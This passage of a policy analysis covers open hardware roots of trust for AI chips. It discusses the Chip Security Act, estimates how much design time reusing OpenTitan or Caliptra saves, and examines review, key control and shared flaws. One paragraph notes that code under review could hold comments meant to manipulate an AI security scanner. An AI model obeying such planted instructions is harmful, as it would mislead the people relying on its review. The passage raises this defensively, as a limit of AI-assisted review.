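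Another objection is that foreign buyers may see tracked chips as American surveillance and buy from someone else, as Transformer notes. An open design would help somewhat, because buyers could look for hidden functions. Shared control over updates would reassure those who fear that the US government could switch their chips off. But buyers would still have to verify that their chips matched the published design, and neither measure would satisfy buyers who object to any monitoring.

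An executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules were already time-consuming even for customers who had passed every check. He said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

### The Chip Security Act

Before the *Chip Security Act* was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster planned rules that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The bill, which Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced with Foster and six others on 15 May 2025, was milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

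The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to the legislative news site Legis1. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law soon, but it had not by 5 December.

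The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would not require an open root of trust or even new hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would also count. The Commerce Department would have one year, instead of the original bill's 180 days, to choose one of these options and require it for exported AI chips. If the act passes with this text in December 2026, the deadline will be December 2027. Most chipmakers could meet that deadline only with software, firmware or inspections.

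Any stronger mechanisms would come later. The department would have two years to assess them and then up to two more to require them, so a requirement could come as late as December 2030. That would leave time to build a root of trust into a new generation of chips, but the department could also decide to require nothing further. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants much faster action, notes that the original bill made this step mandatory.

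Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would make one of the proposals' harder requirements law, but chipmakers might still prefer to meet it with firmware on their own proprietary processors rather than adopt OpenTitan or Caliptra.

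## How much time reuse could save: a worked estimate

Reusing OpenTitan or Caliptra could bring an AI accelerator with a new root of trust to market about two years sooner than designing a block from scratch at OpenTitan's pace. Few chipmakers would otherwise have to start from scratch at that pace. A company that can build a block faster, or already owns one, would save much less time and perhaps none.

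### The saving rule

A company can design an accelerator and its security block in parallel, but it can't tape out the chip until both are ready. The time to tapeout is therefore the longer of the two design times:

time to tapeout = max(accelerator, security block)

Reuse shortens only the second of these, so the saving is:

saving = max(accelerator, new block) − max(accelerator, reused block)

Reuse therefore saves time only if the rest of the chip would have had to wait for a new security block. If the accelerator would take longer to design than a new block, both terms equal the accelerator's design time and the saving is zero. Reuse may still save money and labor.

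Four assumptions give a starting point:

| Step | Assumed months |
|---|---|
| Accelerator, from start of design to tapeout | 24 |
| From tapeout to launch | 12 |
| New security block at OpenTitan's pace | 48 |
| Integrating a reused block | 12 |

The accelerator figures have the most support. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years as the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch. *Design Conductor* (2026), on an AI agent that designs processors, puts the time to bring a leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months, with a team of hundreds and a cost well over $400 million. The 12 months assumed after tapeout are consistent with Nvidia's Rubin generation. Its chips were in the factory in August 2025, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and a year later Nvidia (2026) described the platform as in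 full production. The two assumptions add up to three years, the same time that Petrie and Aarne's sources gave them for a major change to an Nvidia design.

The 48 months run from OpenTitan's public launch to the tapeout date in the project's own timeline, though that date is probably five months too late. The first design still took longer than 48 months, because private work on it began before the launch.

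The 12 months for integration are the weakest assumption, since no company has published how long this took. Fortunately, the result doesn't depend on it much:

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator ready | 24 months | 24 months |
| Security block ready | 48 months | 12 months |
| Tapeout | 48 months | 24 months |
| Launch | 60 months | 36 months |
| Older chips displaced at the frontier | 7.7 to 8.9 years | 5.7 to 6.9 years |

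Reuse cuts the work on the block by 36 months but brings the launch forward by only 24, because the accelerator then takes longer than the block. The block would be ready a year before the accelerator, so integration could take twice as long as assumed without delaying the launch. Even 23 months, the time between Darjeeling's early release and Rivos's provisioning announcement, would fit.

The last row adds the time older chips take to fall out of frontier use, which Epoch AI puts at 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a company started in December 2026, its older chips would fall out of frontier use between about August 2032 and late 2033 with reuse, and two years later without it.

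Both results are longer than the two to five years that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives for making new chips with stronger security and saturating the world's stock with them. The low end looks too optimistic, because a company would have to design and make the chips and displace the old ones in less time than Epoch AI's fastest estimate for displacement alone.

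### Changing the assumptions

The saving is much more sensitive to how long a new block would take, and to what else has to go into the chip:

| Change to the starting assumptions | Launch without reuse (months) | Launch with reuse (months) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| New governance logic takes 30 months, in parallel | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| The same logic can start only after the root of trust is ready | 90 | 54 | 36 |
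| New block takes 16 months, like Caliptra 1.0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| New block takes 30 months, like Caliptra 2.0 | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Accelerator takes 36 months | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Accelerator takes 9 months, like Jalapeño | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| AI tools halve all design times before tapeout | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Accelerator already has a proprietary root of trust | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Governance logic means the parts that neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra supplies, such as a counter that can track the accelerator's work. If engineers need 30 months to develop it, they finish six months after the accelerator is ready, and the saving falls to 18 months. Without reuse, the same 30 months add no delay, because the root of trust takes longer to develop.

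This assumes that the engineers can work on the logic before the root of trust exists. If they have to wait for it, reuse saves the full 36 months. The actual saving is probably somewhere in between, because some work, such as designing the counter, doesn't need a root of trust, but testing signed reports does. An open design lets developers start on the first day. lowRISC suggests running OpenTitan in a simulator or on a reprogrammable chip, so a team could write and test its reporting firmware years before it had its own chip.

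If a new block were developed at Caliptra's pace, reuse would save no time, because Caliptra's founders went from version 0.5 to version 1.0 in 16 months, within the accelerator's 24-month schedule. This estimate is slightly too low because the 16 months exclude earlier private work and the time needed to integrate the block into a chip. If integration took another 12 months, the new block would be ready after 28 months, and reuse would save four. Version 2.0 took 30 months, so adding the same 12 months would bring the saving to 18.

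A company such as Nvidia, which already has a working proprietary root of trust, may save no time by switching to an open one. Switching would let outsiders inspect the design, which matters little to most customers but could be essential to an international agreement. Under the assumptions above, it would not delay the chip, because 12 months of integration fit within the accelerator's schedule.

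Reuse could matter more for accelerators that are developed faster. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tapeout, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. On a nine-month schedule, even a reused block would delay the chip by three months, and a new block developed at OpenTitan's pace would delay it by more than three years. Companies would not accept the longer delay, so they would reuse a block, buy one or leave the feature out. Jalapeño itself partly reflects reuse, since Broadcom reuses much of its own logic across its customers' chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

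However, AI tools that shorten the design of an accelerator should also shorten the design of a security block, so it would be a mistake to combine Jalapeño's speed with OpenTitan's in one estimate. If the tools halved every design time, the saving would also halve, from 24 months to 12.

Product schedules also make the saving come in larger steps than the table shows. Nvidia aims to release a new generation every year, and a block that misses the cutoff for one generation has to wait for the next. A calculated saving of 18 months would therefore be either 12 or 24 months in practice. A calculated saving of four months would usually save no time, but about one time in three it would get the block into an earlier generation and save a year.

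### Adding a respin

Almost every chip project in the 2026 survey by Siemens needed a respin, and a full one probably takes six to twelve months. Taking nine months as a middle value gives three cases:

| Which chip needs the respin | Launch without reuse (months) | Launch with reuse (months) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 69 | 45 | 24 |
| Only the one with a new block | 69 | 36 | 33 |
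| Only the one with a reused block | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The first case is the most likely, because most respins result from problems elsewhere on the chip. It delays the launch but doesn't change the time saved. With reuse, older chips would then fall behind the frontier after about 6.5 to 7.7 years instead of 5.7 to 6.9.

In the second case, which supporters of reuse hope for, a tested block avoids a fault that a new one would have had. The third case could happen if the integrator connects the reused block wrongly, for example so that the host's measurements can bypass it. Nobody has the data to say which of the two is more common.

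Jalapeño's second version could have carried a security fix without extra delay. Shan and colleagues report that it was already in the factory by August 2026, nine months after the first tapeout, and that it improves performance per watt by about 25%. A fault found a month too late to be fixed in that version would need its own version. For a chip made on the most advanced process, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that one set of masks, the templates a factory uses to print the circuits, costs over $30 million. Some companies might prefer to ship the chip and restrict the faulty function in firmware.

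The 12 months from tapeout to launch may already include a respin for an experienced company like Nvidia, but they look short for a new team. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's production to ramp up gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year, up to 25 months after tapeout. A longer wait at this stage delays both launches equally, so it does not affect the saving.

### Whether OpenTitan is a fair baseline

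The estimate uses OpenTitan mainly because it is the best-documented case of a team building a root of trust from scratch and getting it into products. OpenTitan also had to withstand physical attack, as a hardware block for governance would.

In other ways it is a poor guide to what a chipmaker would do today. The partners also had to finish a complete microcontroller and start an open-source project. A team starting now could read the partners' tests and documentation, as well as two public designs and their bug lists, even if it copied none of the code.

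AI tools weaken the comparison further, since OpenTitan's engineers did most of their work before such tools were useful. In March 2026, *Design Conductor* described an agent that had designed a processor able to run Linux. By May, a newer version had taken 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. Neither is a security chip, and writing RTL is only part of the work. Even so, two to three years now seems more plausible than four for a well-funded team to get a root of trust to tapeout, though this is a guess. If the accelerator itself takes 24 months, reuse would then save between zero and 12 months.

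The larger problem is that a company that doesn't use OpenTitan or Caliptra often wouldn't design its own block from scratch. It could license a closed block or reuse the one from its last chip. Either would probably be ready before the accelerator, so an open design would not shorten the schedule.

The 24-month figure therefore applies best to an organization that has no root of trust of its own and can't use a closed one, such as a group of governments building hardware for a treaty or a new chip company that wants to sell to both sides. Without reuse, they might need several years of design, perhaps more than OpenTitan took if the partners didn't trust one another.

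### Whether reuse shortens review

The calculation so far leaves out the time outsiders need to examine the design. Suppose a review takes 12 months, can't start until the block is ready, and has to finish before tapeout. A new block would be ready at month 48 and reviewed by month 60, so the launch would come at month 72. A reused block would be integrated by month 12 and reviewed by month 24, just as the accelerator was finished, so the launch would still come at month 36. The saving would rise from 24 months to 36.

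Reviewers of an open design can save even more time, because they can start on the public code before anyone has integrated it. But if they insist on examining the manufactured chip, that part of the review comes after tapeout in both cases, so it delays both launches and adds nothing to the saving.

With AI tools, it takes less work to review a reused block again after changing it. MacDonald and colleagues needed only four configuration files to set up their system for a new project. An integrator could set up the system for its own version of the block and scan that version repeatedly.

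However, of the 22 security bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed without issuing a public identifier, the system missed ten with both AI models. Most of these involved either requirements in outside standards, such as a FIPS 140-3 rule about encryption keys, or protections that hardware has to maintain through a reset. Both kinds matter to an integrator, because it needs its own certificate and connects the block to a new set of resets. The system also simulates hardware one module at a time, so it can't test how the block behaves inside a complete AI chip.

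Reuse should therefore greatly shorten the review of unchanged code, but it should shorten the review of the finished chip much less. A company that releases a new chip every year would have to repeat at least some of the integration and certification work each time.

### Whether a rival state would accept the design

Saving time on the block does little for an agreement if one side refuses to trust the block. Four companies vote on Caliptra's technical questions, according to CHIPS Alliance, and all four are American. OpenTitan has a British host and partners in several countries, but this might not reassure China, because Google started the project and a Taiwanese company makes its first chip. No government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept either design.

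The licenses reduce a state's dependence on the two projects. Both use the Apache 2 license, which lets anyone copy, change and manufacture the design. When lowRISC (2023) released Darjeeling under this license, it invited "further innovation and exploitation". A state could take one version, review it for as long as it liked and refuse any later change, without needing a vote in either project.

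A state that doesn't trust the chip's designer would almost certainly want its own review. Baker and colleagues argue that such a state has to check both that the manufactured chip matches the published design and that the design has no backdoor. Published code lets reviewers look for a backdoor, but a subtle one can look like an ordinary mistake.

AI reviewers would help a suspicious state less than they help the developers. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the system, such as comments with instructions to the AI model. That is reasonable for maintainers scanning their own project, but not for a state scanning a rival's. The state could strip out the comments and use the system's support for open-weight models to run them on its own computers, but it would still need human experts.

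Even a clean design doesn't settle who holds the keys. A designer can normally sign firmware updates, and so could install a version that reports falsely. Baker and colleagues conclude that states would need a secure way to revoke keys, and that generating the keys safely is also difficult when neither the designer nor the factory is trusted. Reusing a block doesn't change how long this work takes, because the same problems arise with a new one.

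To avoid trusting any single supplier, Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from three different manufacturers. All three processors would run the same instructions, and the chip would follow the majority. A single compromised processor could not falsify a result on its own, although it might be able to sabotage the chip. Another option is to run the logic on reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure may make physical alterations easier to spot.

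The first of these ideas could cancel the saving. If one side insists on its own processor, designed from scratch in 48 months, the accelerator has to wait for it even if the other two are ready sooner, and the launch moves back to 60 months. If all three manufacturers start from OpenTitan instead, the saving remains, but the three processors may contain the same mistakes, which a vote among them would not catch.

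### Flaws that every vendor shares

Chips that reuse the same block also share its flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM that could let altered firmware run while attestation still reported the approved version to a verifier. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw medium (5.6 out of 10), partly because an attacker would first have to compromise the second controller's firmware. A state that operates its own chips and wants to cheat might find that easier than an ordinary attacker would.

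This flaw would not have stopped every vendor at once, because it affects only ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, and only chips that use Caliptra with the second controller. Whether an attacker can exploit it also depends on how the integrator protected certain memory. Vendors adopt new releases at different times and integrate them differently, so they rarely share every flaw. But if they had all built an affected ROM into chips due for launch, each would have had to choose between a respin of six to twelve months and shipping with the flaw.

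Whether sharing a design is riskier depends on what an agreement needs. Suppose, only for illustration, that there are four vendors and each design has a 20% chance of a serious flaw in silicon.

| | Four independent designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one vendor's chips have a serious flaw | 59% | 20% |
| Chance that all four vendors' chips do | 0.16% | 20% |

A state that wants to cheat needs only one kind of chip to be flawed, provided it can get enough of them, so a shared design is safer against cheating. It may be even safer than the table suggests, because reviewers can concentrate on one block instead of four. But if verifiers have to reject every flawed chip, a shared design makes it far more likely that no approved chips are left to buy. The agreement might then have to be suspended or rely on inspections until new chips arrive.

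Separate designs are also less independent than the table assumes. Different teams make similar mistakes, buy parts from the same suppliers and copy from the same public code, as Caliptra's developers did from OpenTitan. A second open design would still be useful in case the first proved flawed. Its developers could work on it while the first was in use, so it need not delay the first accelerators.
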